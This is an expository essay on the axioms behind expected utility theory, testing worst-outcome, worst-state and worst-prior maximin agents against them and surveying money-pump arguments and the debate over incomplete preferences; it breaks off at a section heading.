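# The axioms behind expected utility, and which of them a maximin agent obeys

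## Preferences, lotteries, acts and three kinds of maximin agent

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Under the standard theory, expected utility theory, the agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. It isn't obvious that a sensible agent has to average in this way, but in 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave a reason that doesn't assume averaging. They proved that any agent whose preferences meet a few conditions, called axioms, chooses as if it were maximising an expected utility. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a similar result for choices where the probabilities aren't given.

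One way to see how restrictive the axioms are is to test them on an agent who seems not to average over outcomes. A maximin agent judges each option by its worst possible outcome and chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. People do use this rule. Someone who turns down a 99% chance of a fortune because the other 1% is ruin may be reasoning this way. The rule is also precise, so if it conflicts with expected utility theory, it must violate at least one specific axiom.

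### What preferences are about

An agent *weakly prefers* A to B (A ≽ B) when it regards A as at least as good as B. It *strictly prefers* A to B (A ≻ B) when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and it is *indifferent* (A ~ B) when both hold. An agent who cares only about money strictly prefers $10 to $5, and is indifferent between a ten-dollar note and two fives. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), whereas the "revealed preference" school in economics identifies it with choices or dispositions to choose. An axiom can look more plausible on one of these readings than on the other.

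An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. If someone who owns $1,000 wins $100, the outcome is strictly speaking a total wealth of $1,100, though writers usually leave out the part that no choice affects, here the original $1,000.

A *lottery* assigns stated probabilities to outcomes. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), is a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. A sure outcome is also a lottery, with probability 1 on a single prize.

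Lotteries can themselves be prizes. A *mixture* of two lotteries yields the first with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use a match that ends in a win, a draw or a loss. One lottery gives a win probability 0.6 and a loss 0.4, and another gives a win 0.2, a draw 0.3 and a loss 0.5. If a fair coin decides which one is played, the chance of a win is half of 0.6 plus half of 0.2, or 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.15 for a draw and 0.45 for a loss. The mixture is the lottery with those three probabilities. This assumes that the agent cares about the final chances and not about how many stages of luck produced them.

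Often nobody states any probabilities, so Savage's framework starts from *states*, which are the ways the world might be that the agent does not control, and *acts*, which assign an outcome to each state. Suppose a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The act of cracking the sixth egg into the bowl assigns a six-egg omelette to the state in which it is fresh and no omelette to the state in which it is rotten. Leaving it out assigns a five-egg omelette to both. If the cook learns that one egg in ten is rotten, the first act becomes a lottery that gives a six-egg omelette with probability 0.9 and no omelette with probability 0.1. The lottery does not record which state leads to which outcome, so different acts can produce the same lottery. For example, winning $10 if a fair coin lands heads is a different act from winning $10 if it lands tails, but both give a 0.5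 probability of $10.

### Having a score and having an expected utility

It is easy to run together two claims about numbers. The weaker one is that some assignment of numbers puts the options in the agent's order:

A ≽ B exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B).

Any such V is an *ordinal representation* of the preferences. Only the order of its values matters, so V + 7 and V³ represent the same preferences as V. Likewise, assigning three options the values 1, 2, 3 represents the same preferences as assigning them 1, 2, 1000.

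The stronger claim is that the score of an option can be the probability-weighted average of the scores of its outcomes. For a lottery L that gives outcome x the probability L(x), this means

U(L) = Σ L(x) · u(x),

with the sum running over the outcomes. When some u makes this U an ordinal representation of the agent's preferences over lotteries, the agent has an *expected-utility representation*. For acts the formula is the same except that the probabilities belong to states: U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)), where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s. Here P has to be found along with u.

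Ordinal utilities can't be meaningfully averaged, because they record only the order of outcomes and not the distances between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an even chance of two outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even chance of two outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first lottery ranks higher. But relabelling the 5 as a 10 preserves the order of the outcomes and raises the second average to 5, so the second lottery then ranks higher.

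Preferences over lotteries can supply those distances. An agent might prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as holiday destinations. We offer it a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until it is indifferent. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4, because that is the lottery's average. If we instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be 4, which is again three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. We can choose the zero and the size of the unit freely, and the agent's preferences then determine the other utilities.

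This is what *unique up to positive affine transformation* means: any two utility functions that do the job are related by u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero. Temperature scales behave the same way. To get from Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiply by 9/5 and add 32. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice as large as a rise from 20°C to 25°C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, where the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees. On the other hand, 20°C is not "twice as hot" as 10°C in any sense that survives the conversion, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Utilities likewise support comparisons of differences but not talk of one outcome being twice as good as another. Changing the scale in this way is harmless to expected utility because the average changes in step:

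Σ L(x) · (a·u(x) + b) = a · Σ L(x) · u(x) + b.

Whichever lottery had the higher average before still has it.

A *representation theorem* connects preferences to numbers of this sort. It shows that if preferences meet stated conditions, a representation of a given form exists, and it usually also states how far the preferences fix the numbers. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers preferences over lotteries. Savage's theorem covers preferences over acts and gives a unique probability function as well as a utility function. These theorems derive the numbers from the preferences, so the agent need not have calculated anything.

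An agent can be an expected-utility maximiser even if the score it gives lotteries is not an expectation. Suppose an agent scores lotteries over money by squaring the expected number of dollars. An even chance of $0 or $10 scores 25, but the two outcomes taken alone score 0 and 100, which average 50, so the score is not an expectation. Yet squaring preserves the order of non-negative numbers, so this agent ranks every lottery exactly as an agent who maximises expected dollars would, and its preferences have an expected-utility representation. To show that a maximin agent is not an expected-utility maximiser, it is therefore not enough to point out that "take the minimum" is a different formula from "take the average". One has to show that no order-preserving rescaling of the minimum would turn it into an average. The axioms are useful for this because they concern only the preferences, which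 stay the same under every such rescaling.

### Three agents who look at the worst case

The meaning of "the worst that can happen" depends on whether the agent has been given probabilities, has none, or has several candidate probability distributions. In each case below, u gives the utility of an outcome.

The *worst-outcome agent* ranks lotteries by the worst outcome that has any positive probability:

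W(L) = min { u(x) : L(x) > 0 }.

Osborne and Rubinstein give this agent as an example in their textbook and call it the pessimist. The agent uses the stated probabilities only to tell which outcomes are possible.

The *worst-state agent* ranks acts by their outcome in the worst state and uses no probabilities:

M(f) = min over states s of u(f(s)).

(With infinitely many states there may be no lowest value, and the greatest lower bound takes its place.) This is the maximin rule of classical decision theory. Its best-known ancestor is von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which Mosquera, Borm and colleagues (2008), in *Characterizing cautious choice*, describe as a cornerstone of game theory. The theorem deals with two players whose interests are exactly opposed. Each can choose a strategy at random, and each makes its lowest expected payoff as high as possible. Caution makes sense there because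 each player gains when the other loses. The statistician Abraham Wald brought the idea into statistics in work published between 1939 and 1950, replacing the opponent with an unknown state of nature. Nature has no stake in the result, so that reason for caution no longer applies. Wald claimed only that the rule is reasonable in general when a prior probability distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. Sniedovich, in *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, traces minimax reasoning back to Euler and Lambert in the eighteenth century and the problem of keeping the largest measurement error small. He also reports that Wald's version now dominates robust optimisation, the branch of applied mathematics that looks for plans which hold up under every scenario considered.

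The *worst-prior agent* sits between having a probability and having none. It holds a set C of probability measures over the states, works out an act's expected utility under each of them, and keeps the lowest:

J(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(f(s)).

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave axioms for this rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. They began with a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while urn B holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people do not mind which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B fits these preferences, because it would have to be below one half for people to prefer urn A when betting on black, and above one half for them to prefer it when betting on red. An agent who considers every mix possible and scores each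 bet by its least favourable mix has exactly these preferences.

The three rules can disagree completely. Suppose a thick disc can land heads, tails or on its edge when tossed, and three options pay the following amounts, with utility equal to dollars.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Jackpot | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Fragile | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The worst-outcome agent needs probabilities, so we give it one half for heads, one half for tails and zero for the edge. The worst-state agent gets only the table. The worst-prior agent considers every prior that gives heads a probability from 0.3 to 0.7, the edge a probability from 0 to 0.1, and tails the remainder.

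| Agent | Fixed | Jackpot | Fragile | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-outcome | 3 | 2 | 4 | Fragile, Fixed, Jackpot |
| Worst-state | 3 | 2 | 0 | Fixed, Jackpot, Fragile |
| Worst-prior | 3 | 4.4 | 3.9 | Jackpot, Fragile, Fixed |

Each option ranks first for one agent and last for another. The worst-outcome agent ranks Fragile first because Fragile's one bad result has probability zero. If that probability rose to one in a million, Fragile's score would drop from 4 to 0 and it would rank last. The worst-prior agent scores Jackpot using the least favourable measure for that option, which gives heads a probability of 0.3, so the score is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4. For Fragile, the least favourable measure gives heads a probability of 0.3 and the edge 0.1, so the score is 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.9.

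For the worst-state agent, only the order of the payoffs matters, as Mosquera and colleagues remark, and the same is true of the worst-outcome agent. The worst-prior agent is also affected by their sizes, because it takes averages before it takes a minimum. If Jackpot's top prize is lowered from 10 to 6, which is still the largest number in the table, the first two agents keep their rankings, but the worst-prior agent's ranking changes because Jackpot's score falls to 3.2, below Fragile's 3.9.

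An expected-utility maximiser who accepts the stated probabilities of one half, one half and zero would score the original options at 3, 6 and 4.5, and so rank them in the same order as the worst-prior agent. Agreement over three options proves very little, because a representation must reproduce the agent's ranking of every option in the domain.

Decision rules commonly work by scoring acts. *Games and Decisions* (Luce and Raiffa, 1957) presents maximin and several of its rivals as different ways of assigning a number to each act. In one of its examples, one act yields 2, 12 or −3 depending on the state, and another yields 5, 5 or −1. Someone who treats the states as equally likely takes the first, with an average of 3⅔ against 3. A worst-state agent takes the second, because −1 is better than −3. Both agents' preferences have an ordinal representation, as do those of the worst-outcome and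 worst-prior agents, whose scores are W and J. The open question is whether some other scoring of the same preferences is an expected utility. If there is none, the agent must violate at least one of the axioms that would guarantee it, and we need to find out which.

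## What any numerical score requires: completeness and transitivity

Two of the axioms, *completeness* and *transitivity*, concern only the order of the options, and any agent who ranks options by a real-valued score V obeys both. Such an agent regards A as at least as good as B, written A ≽ B, exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B). Completeness requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for any two options, and this holds because, of any two real numbers, at least one is greater than or equal to the other. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C, and this holds because V(A) ≥ V(B) and V(B) ≥ V(C) together imply V(A) ≥ V(C). A preference relation with both properties is a *weak order*.

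If utilities have a lower limit, the scores W, M and J are real numbers, so all three maximin agents have complete and transitive preferences. If these agents are not expected-utility maximisers, they must violate some other axiom.

### From an order to a score

Conversely, if an agent has finitely many options and its preferences are complete and transitive, those preferences can be represented by a numerical score. We can score each option by the number of options it is at least as good as. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as every option B is at least as good as, so A's score is at least as high. If A ≽ B fails, then B ≻ A by completeness. B's score then counts every option that A's does, plus B itself, so it is strictly higher. So preferences over a finite set have an ordinal representation exactly when they are complete and transitive, which the Stanford Encyclopedia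 of Philosophy gives as its first theorem.

With infinitely many options, the counts may be infinite. The method still works if we can list the options as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, in which case the set is *countable*. We add a half for x₁, a quarter for x₂, an eighth for x₃, and so on, instead of adding 1 for each option. The total never exceeds 1, and the same argument applies.

No list can include every lottery over $0 and $10, because there is one for each probability and the real numbers between 0 and 1 cannot be listed. In 1954 the economist Gerard Debreu gave an extra condition for uncountable sets like this. There must be a countable set Z of options such that, whenever A ≻ B, some z in Z satisfies A ≽ z ≽ B. For an agent who prefers higher chances of $10, Z can be the lotteries whose probabilities are fractions, because a fraction lies between any two real numbers. To build the score,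 we assign the members of Z the weights one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on. The score of an option A includes the weight of each z once if A ≽ z and a second time if A ≻ z. When A ≻ B, the z between them adds more to A's score than to B's. A weak order without such a set has no real-valued score.

### Leximin has an order but no score

Leximin is similar to maximin but fails Debreu's condition. It compares the worst outcomes first, then the second-worst, and so on until two differ. If one act yields 2 or 5 depending on the state and another yields 2 or 9, a maximin agent is indifferent, but a leximin agent prefers the second.

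Leximin compares two acts by listing each act's payoffs from lowest to highest and ranking higher the act with the larger payoff at the first place where the lists differ. If the lists are identical, the acts tie, so leximin is complete. It is transitive for the same reason that alphabetical order is. If A ranks above B because of one place in the lists, and B ranks above C because of another, then all three lists agree before the earlier of those places, and A has a larger payoff than C there.

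Now let the payoffs be any real numbers, and suppose that some real-valued score V represents leximin over acts with two states. For each real number r, let Low(r) pay r in one state and r + 1 in the other, and let High(r) pay r and r + 2. Their worst payoffs are equal and High(r) has the better second payoff, so V(Low(r)) < V(High(r)). Pick a fraction q(r) between these two values. If s is any number greater than r, then Low(s) beats High(r), because its worst payoff is higher. Therefore

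q(r) < V(High(r)) < V(Low(s)) < q(s).

Different real numbers thus correspond to different fractions. This is impossible because the fractions are countable and the real numbers are not, so V does not exist.

Debreu's condition fails here because any act ranked between Low(r) and High(r) must also have r as its worst payoff, so Z would need a separate member for every real number and could not be countable. If payoffs came only in whole cents, the acts would be countable and a numerical score could represent leximin. But with real-valued payoffs, an agent's preferences can be complete and transitive and still have no ordinal representation, let alone an expected-utility one.

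### A pump for cyclic preferences

Scoring rules obey these axioms, but that is not a reason to rank options by a score. The usual argument that a rational agent must obey the axioms is the *money pump*, a series of choices in which an agent that knows the whole series in advance pays for what it could have kept for free.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a new professor in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, since each step up in rank brings more prestige for only a little less money, but he prefers C to A because C pays a lot more. The dean takes a $20 bribe to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor then has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

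A professor who knows that exactly these three offers are coming can avoid this. He knows he would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave him with contract A minus $60. He therefore declines the second and keeps C, having paid $20 for a contract he prefers to A. Reasoning from the last choice back to the first is called *backward induction*.

Gustafsson answers with a series of offers that works on someone who looks ahead. The dean first offers to let the professor pay $20 to keep A and leave. If he refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B at no charge, and if he refuses that, to swap A for C at no charge. Accepting any offer ends the series.

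- At the last offer the professor would take C, which he prefers to A.
- Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C. He prefers B, so he would accept.
- Refusing the first offer therefore means getting B. He prefers A to B even at a cost of $20, so he pays.

He could have kept A for nothing by refusing three times. Earlier money pumps worked only if the agent would go on trusting its own rationality after making an irrational choice. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* introduced this kind of pump, which doesn't need that assumption because every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. If the professor's preferences hold despite small changes in money, a longer version costs him more than $1,000,000.

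Few people will ever receive offers like the dean's, but Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on how likely they are. He assumes that if preferences would force an irrational choice in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. His reason is that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck.

### From cycles to transitivity

Preferences can violate transitivity without forming a strict cycle. Mongin (2012) pointed out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump doesn't work in these cases. Suppose someone who cares only about taste can't tell coffee with one lump of sugar from coffee with two, or two lumps from three, but can tell one from three. She is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, yet she prefers three to one. She won't pay to switch between cups that taste the same to her.

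Gustafsson's solution is to build gambles out of the cups. Take three events, exactly one of which will happen, each with some positive probability.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| G2 | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| G3 | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

G1 gives her a cup she prefers to G2's if event 1 happens, and one she likes equally well otherwise. A dominance principle then requires her to prefer G1 to G2. It likewise requires her to prefer G2 to G3 because of event 3, and G3 to G1 because of event 2. Her preferences now form a strict cycle, so she will accept the dean's offers.

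This argument depends heavily on the dominance principle. Gustafsson gives another version that instead assumes that making one of two equally good options slightly worse makes it less preferred than the other. But that assumption is a special case of transitivity, so a critic of transitivity can deny it. The dominance principle avoids this circularity, though not everyone will accept it. With heads and tails equally likely, the worst-outcome agent is indifferent between the Jackpot option, which gives 10 on heads and 2 on tails, and a version that gives only 6 on heads. Dominance requires a strict preference for the original. The agent's preferences are transitive anyway, but this argument could not be its reason for keeping them transitive.

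The philosopher Larry Temkin has challenged transitivity more directly, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his challenge with three cars. Speed stands out when someone compares cars A and B, and B is at least as fast. Safety stands out between B and C, and C is at least as safe. Beauty stands out between A and C, and A may well be more beautiful. If different features matter in different comparisons, it is hard to see why the resulting preferences should be transitive.

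John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means, so it binds anyone whose preferences are judgements about what is better. On his view, the desirability of a fully described option can't depend on what we compare it with. If the comparison changes something the agent cares about, that change belongs in the description of the option.

Gustafsson discusses a case where this redescription looks right. Someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering would be cowardly. Staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes, so there is no cycle. But redescription can remove any cycle. The professor could insist that contract A is a different outcome when the alternative is C. Gustafsson therefore allows us to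 distinguish two outcomes only if rationality doesn't require indifference between them. With this restriction, transitivity can still rule out some preferences, but the axiom now depends on a view about what an agent may reasonably care about. Temkin's opponents have to explain why an agent may not reasonably care about the changing importance of speed, safety and beauty.

### Gaps and small improvements

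Completeness is less widely accepted than transitivity. The game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a passage quoted by *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. If preferences are just dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically, since an agent has to choose something. But if they are judgements, an agent may have no judgement about some pairs of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

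An agent that weakly prefers neither of two options has a *preferential gap* between them. We can distinguish a gap from indifference by slightly improving one option. Suppose an agent prefers neither option in the example, and we add a dollar to the literacy option. An indifferent agent would now prefer the literacy option, so if this agent still has no preference, it has a gap.

Giving literacy and the sixtieth birthdays the same number doesn't help. Literacy plus a dollar would also have to get that number, but the agent prefers literacy plus a dollar to literacy alone, so those two options need different numbers.

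The small-improvement test relies on transitivity. It assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two options, and adding a dollar makes one of them better, the agent will prefer the improved option to the other. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, reverses the argument. If we assume completeness instead, the same reactions show that transitivity fails. Gustafsson mentions such a case, in which someone is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston and remains indifferent when the Boston trip costs $1. We can't tell from the reactions alone which axiom to give up. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) worked out exactly which rationality conditions make such reactions evidence of incompleteness. They argue that the reactions need not be a problem for rational choice, and that any problem arises when the underlying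 preferences are complete.

Many decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring preferences to be *coherently extendible* rather than complete, meaning that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking any other requirement of rationality. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, holds that rationality doesn't require transitivity either, only Suzumura consistency. Preferences are Suzumura consistent if no chain of weak preferences that includes a strict preference leads back to its start. This condition is necessary and sufficient for a complete and transitive extension to exist.

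Gustafsson thinks that completeness is a weaker requirement than it seems. An agent needn't store a verdict on every pair of options as long as it would reach one on comparing them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. This answers the worry that a finite mind couldn't store so many verdicts, but it doesn't help with an agent that compares two options and still reaches no verdict.

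### A pump for completeness

Suppose an agent owns a violin and has a gap between it and a canoe, meaning that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, and that adding or subtracting a dollar or two doesn't change this. A trader offers to swap the violin for the canoe, then offers to swap them back for $1. The agent's preferences permit both swaps, which together would leave it with its original violin and a dollar less. But its preferences don't require it to accept either offer, and it could make the first swap and keep the canoe.

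To force the loss, Gustafsson adds a rule of precaution. Suppose the agent can have X now, or go on to a later choice between a slightly worse X and some Y that it doesn't prefer to X. It should take X. The trader then makes four offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Keep the violin and pay $1.
2. Keep the violin and pay $2.
3. Swap the violin for the canoe.
4. Swap the violin for the canoe and pay $1.

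At the fourth offer the agent may accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the canoe minus $1, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the canoe, so it accepts as a precaution. At the second offer the choice is effectively between the violin minus $2 and the canoe. There is a gap between these too, so the agent may again accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave it with the violin minus $2, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the violin minus $1. So it accepts and pays the dollar, although it could have kept the violin for free by refusing every offer.

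Gustafsson derives the rule of precaution from the simpler pair of swaps. Making both swaps is irrational, so at least one of the swaps must be irrational. The second isn't, because by then the agent is choosing between the canoe and the violin minus $1, and it prefers neither. The first swap must therefore be irrational, even if the agent would have stopped at the canoe, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually does next.

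The full list of premises is long, and completeness needs more of them than transitivity does. The premises listed for transitivity are those of the argument with gambles.

| Premise | Content | Transitivity | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | The agent predicts its later choices and takes them into account, at points it can reach without an irrational choice | Yes | Yes |
| Principle of Unexploitability | It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could keep for free | Yes | Yes |
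| Decision-Tree Separability | Only what the agent can still reach affects what it is rational to choose now | Yes | Yes |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that would force an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational in all | Yes | Yes |
| Possibility of the pump | The series of offers could occur | Yes | Yes |
| Unidimensional Continuity of Preference | An agent that prefers X to Y still does so after some small worsening of X | Yes | |
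| Completeness | The agent has no gaps | Yes | |
| Strong Principle of Eventwise Dominance | A gamble at least as good in every event, and better in one with positive probability, is preferable | Yes | |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some small worsening of at least one option (this is how Gustafsson defines a gap) | | Yes |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives some worsening of one option, it survives some worsening of the other | | Yes |
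| Irrationality of Single Sourings | Giving up X for a later choice between Y and a worsened X, and then taking the worsened X, is irrational | | Yes |
| Principle of Rational Decomposition | If a series of choices is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, some choice in it is irrational | | Yes |
| Principle of Future-Choice Independence | Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent in fact does later | | Yes |

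### Thornley's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent with gaps can escape this pump and every other pump for completeness. His post *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) addresses AI safety researchers who believed that theorems show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose options that are worse by its own preferences. Thornley points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems don't mention exploitation, and that the complete class theorem, which does concern policies that do worse than an available alternative, assumes completeness and transitivity. The remaining arguments use money pumps and depend on premises one can reject.

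His agent never chooses an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. In the simpler pair of swaps, it won't pay $1 to get the violin back after giving it up for the canoe. In the series of four offers, it won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and it won't take the canoe minus $1 after refusing the canoe. Under this policy, refusing the first offer can lead only to the violin or the canoe, with no fee, so the agent has no reason to pay.

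Thornley also argues that the policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming and that it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down A and now faces B and C. Since it uses backward induction, it would have turned down A only if at least one of B and C is no worse than A. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out B, because B is worse than A, and leaving C, which is worse than B. But then, by transitivity, C is also worse than A, so the agent would not have turned down A.

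The professor with cyclic preferences cannot avoid the money pump this way. He would have to refuse C at the last offer to keep contract A without paying, even though he prefers C to A. The money-pump argument against cycles is therefore much stronger than the one against gaps.

Thornley gives up Decision-Tree Separability, since the policy lets an option the agent can no longer have affect what it does next. Gustafsson anticipated this kind of reply. He says that once the agent has given up the violin, the violin is a sunk cost, and that being sure one will stop at the canoe is no help unless it would be irrational not to. That is a fair point about an agent with a preference between its remaining options. When it has none, something else has to settle the choice, and a record of what it has refused seems reasonable to use. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sides with Thornley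 and concludes that rational agents need not be representable as expected-utility maximisers.

Petersen formalized the reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent considers the plans that are acceptable to it now and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. He proved that such an agent never foreseeably ends up worse off than it needed to be. The result extends to choices under uncertainty and requires only Suzumura consistency, not full transitivity.

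### Filling the gaps by trading

One commenter on Thornley's post found completeness quite reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent and useful system that lacks it and doesn't look foolish. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) objected more specifically in *Why Not Subagents?*, arguing that an agent with gaps in its preferences can gain by removing them.

In one example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their preferences as a pair are incomplete, because the pair doesn't rank two pizzas when John and David disagree about which is better.

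| Place in the ranking | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| First | Sausage | Sausage |
| Second | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
| Third | Mushroom | Pepperoni |
| Fourth | Anchovy | Mushroom |
| Last | Cheese | Cheese |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can miss out on pepperoni even though both prefer it to mushroom. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability. If they choose the probabilities so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before, they will get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Both gain, and whenever both vetoes lapse, the pair has a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit themselves to complete ones.

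In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objected that John and David lose out only because they judge each swap separately. A pair that foresees both swaps will compare whole sequences, notice that going from mushroom to anchovy to pepperoni beats staying with mushroom, and make the first swap without a contract. He also described a case in which a commitment gains nothing. A short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p and B otherwise. Half of the time, choosing B would have led to an improved A, and the other half, choosing A would have led to an improved B. The agent misses an improvement on what it chose with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. A commitment helps only if one of these situations is more likely than the other.

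Wentworth answered that looking ahead isn't enough, because a real agent rarely knows which offers it will get. When John and David can swap mushroom for anchovy, they don't yet know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni. This is the best of the replies, since Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows the offers in advance. Petersen partly answers it. His results under uncertainty need only probabilities over what will happen, and he also considers agents that haven't thought of some of the offers. If those offers bring no new options, his rule never leads the agent to act as though it had filled a gap. If they do, the agent may fill some gaps in practice, but his assumptions limit how many. A commenter objected that once Petersen's agent has picked a plan, it behaves just like an agent with complete preferences. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once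 the mule sets off, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was still arbitrary.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that Gustafsson uses completeness as a premise in his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, so an agent that is entitled to incomplete preferences can resist those arguments. A maximin agent can't resist them in this way, because its score ranks every pair of options.

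## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and what each axiom contributes

Completeness and transitivity let an agent rank its options, but they don't require it to rank them by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed two more axioms for that, continuity and independence, which concern mixtures of lotteries. Below, pA + (1 − p)C is the mixture that yields lottery A with probability p and lottery C otherwise.

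### The four axioms and the theorem

Jensen put the axioms into a convenient form in 1967, which Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, adopted. For any lotteries A, B and C:

- *Completeness*: A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- *Transitivity*: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- *Continuity*: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B and B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C.
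- *Independence*: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, continuity means that it still prefers A to B after we add a small enough chance of C to A, and still prefers B to C after we add a small enough chance of A to C. However good or bad an outcome is, a small enough probability of it can be outweighed.

People usually argue for independence by treating the mixtures as two-stage lotteries. The agent gets C with probability 1 − p whichever mixture it picks, so only the difference between A and B seems relevant to the choice.

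The theorem, for a finite set of outcomes, is this. An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that, for all lotteries A and B,

A ≽ B exactly when Σ A(x) · u(x) ≥ Σ B(x) · u(x).

The utility function u is unique up to positive affine transformation. If no such function exists for the maximin agent, that agent must violate continuity or independence.

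Von Neumann and Morgenstern's presentation was hard to follow. According to Fishburn, they treated lotteries between which the agent is indifferent as a single object without telling the reader, and they published their proof only in the second edition of their book, in 1947. Economists took about a decade to agree on what the theorem meant.

The theorem also assumes, without listing it as an axiom, that two options with the same probabilities of the same outcomes count as the same option. Suppose one bet pays $1,000 on heads and nothing on tails, while a second pays $1,200 on heads and loses $80 on tails. If the same coin settles both, the second bet is $200 better on heads and $80 worse on tails. If each bet has its own coin, someone who takes the first may win nothing when the second would have paid $1,200. Each bet's probabilities are the same either way, so the theory requires the same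 choice in both situations. Fishburn finds it far from obvious that a reasonable person would choose the same way.

### Why an expected-utility maximiser obeys the axioms

An expected-utility maximiser ranks lotteries by a real number, which is enough for completeness and transitivity. The other two axioms follow from a property of averages:

U(pA + (1 − p)C) = p·U(A) + (1 − p)·U(C).

Expected utility satisfies independence because the terms for C cancel in the difference between the utilities of pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. This leaves p·(U(A) − U(B)), which is positive whenever U(A) is greater than U(B).

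For continuity, suppose A, B and C have utilities 10, 6 and 0. A mixture of A and C then has utility 10p, which is above 6 when p is greater than 0.6 and below 6 when p is smaller. In general the threshold is

(U(B) − U(C)) / (U(A) − U(C)),

which lies strictly between 0 and 1, so there are suitable probabilities on both sides of it. This works because utilities are finite. If C had a utility of minus infinity, no mixture containing it could beat B.

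### The proof in the other direction

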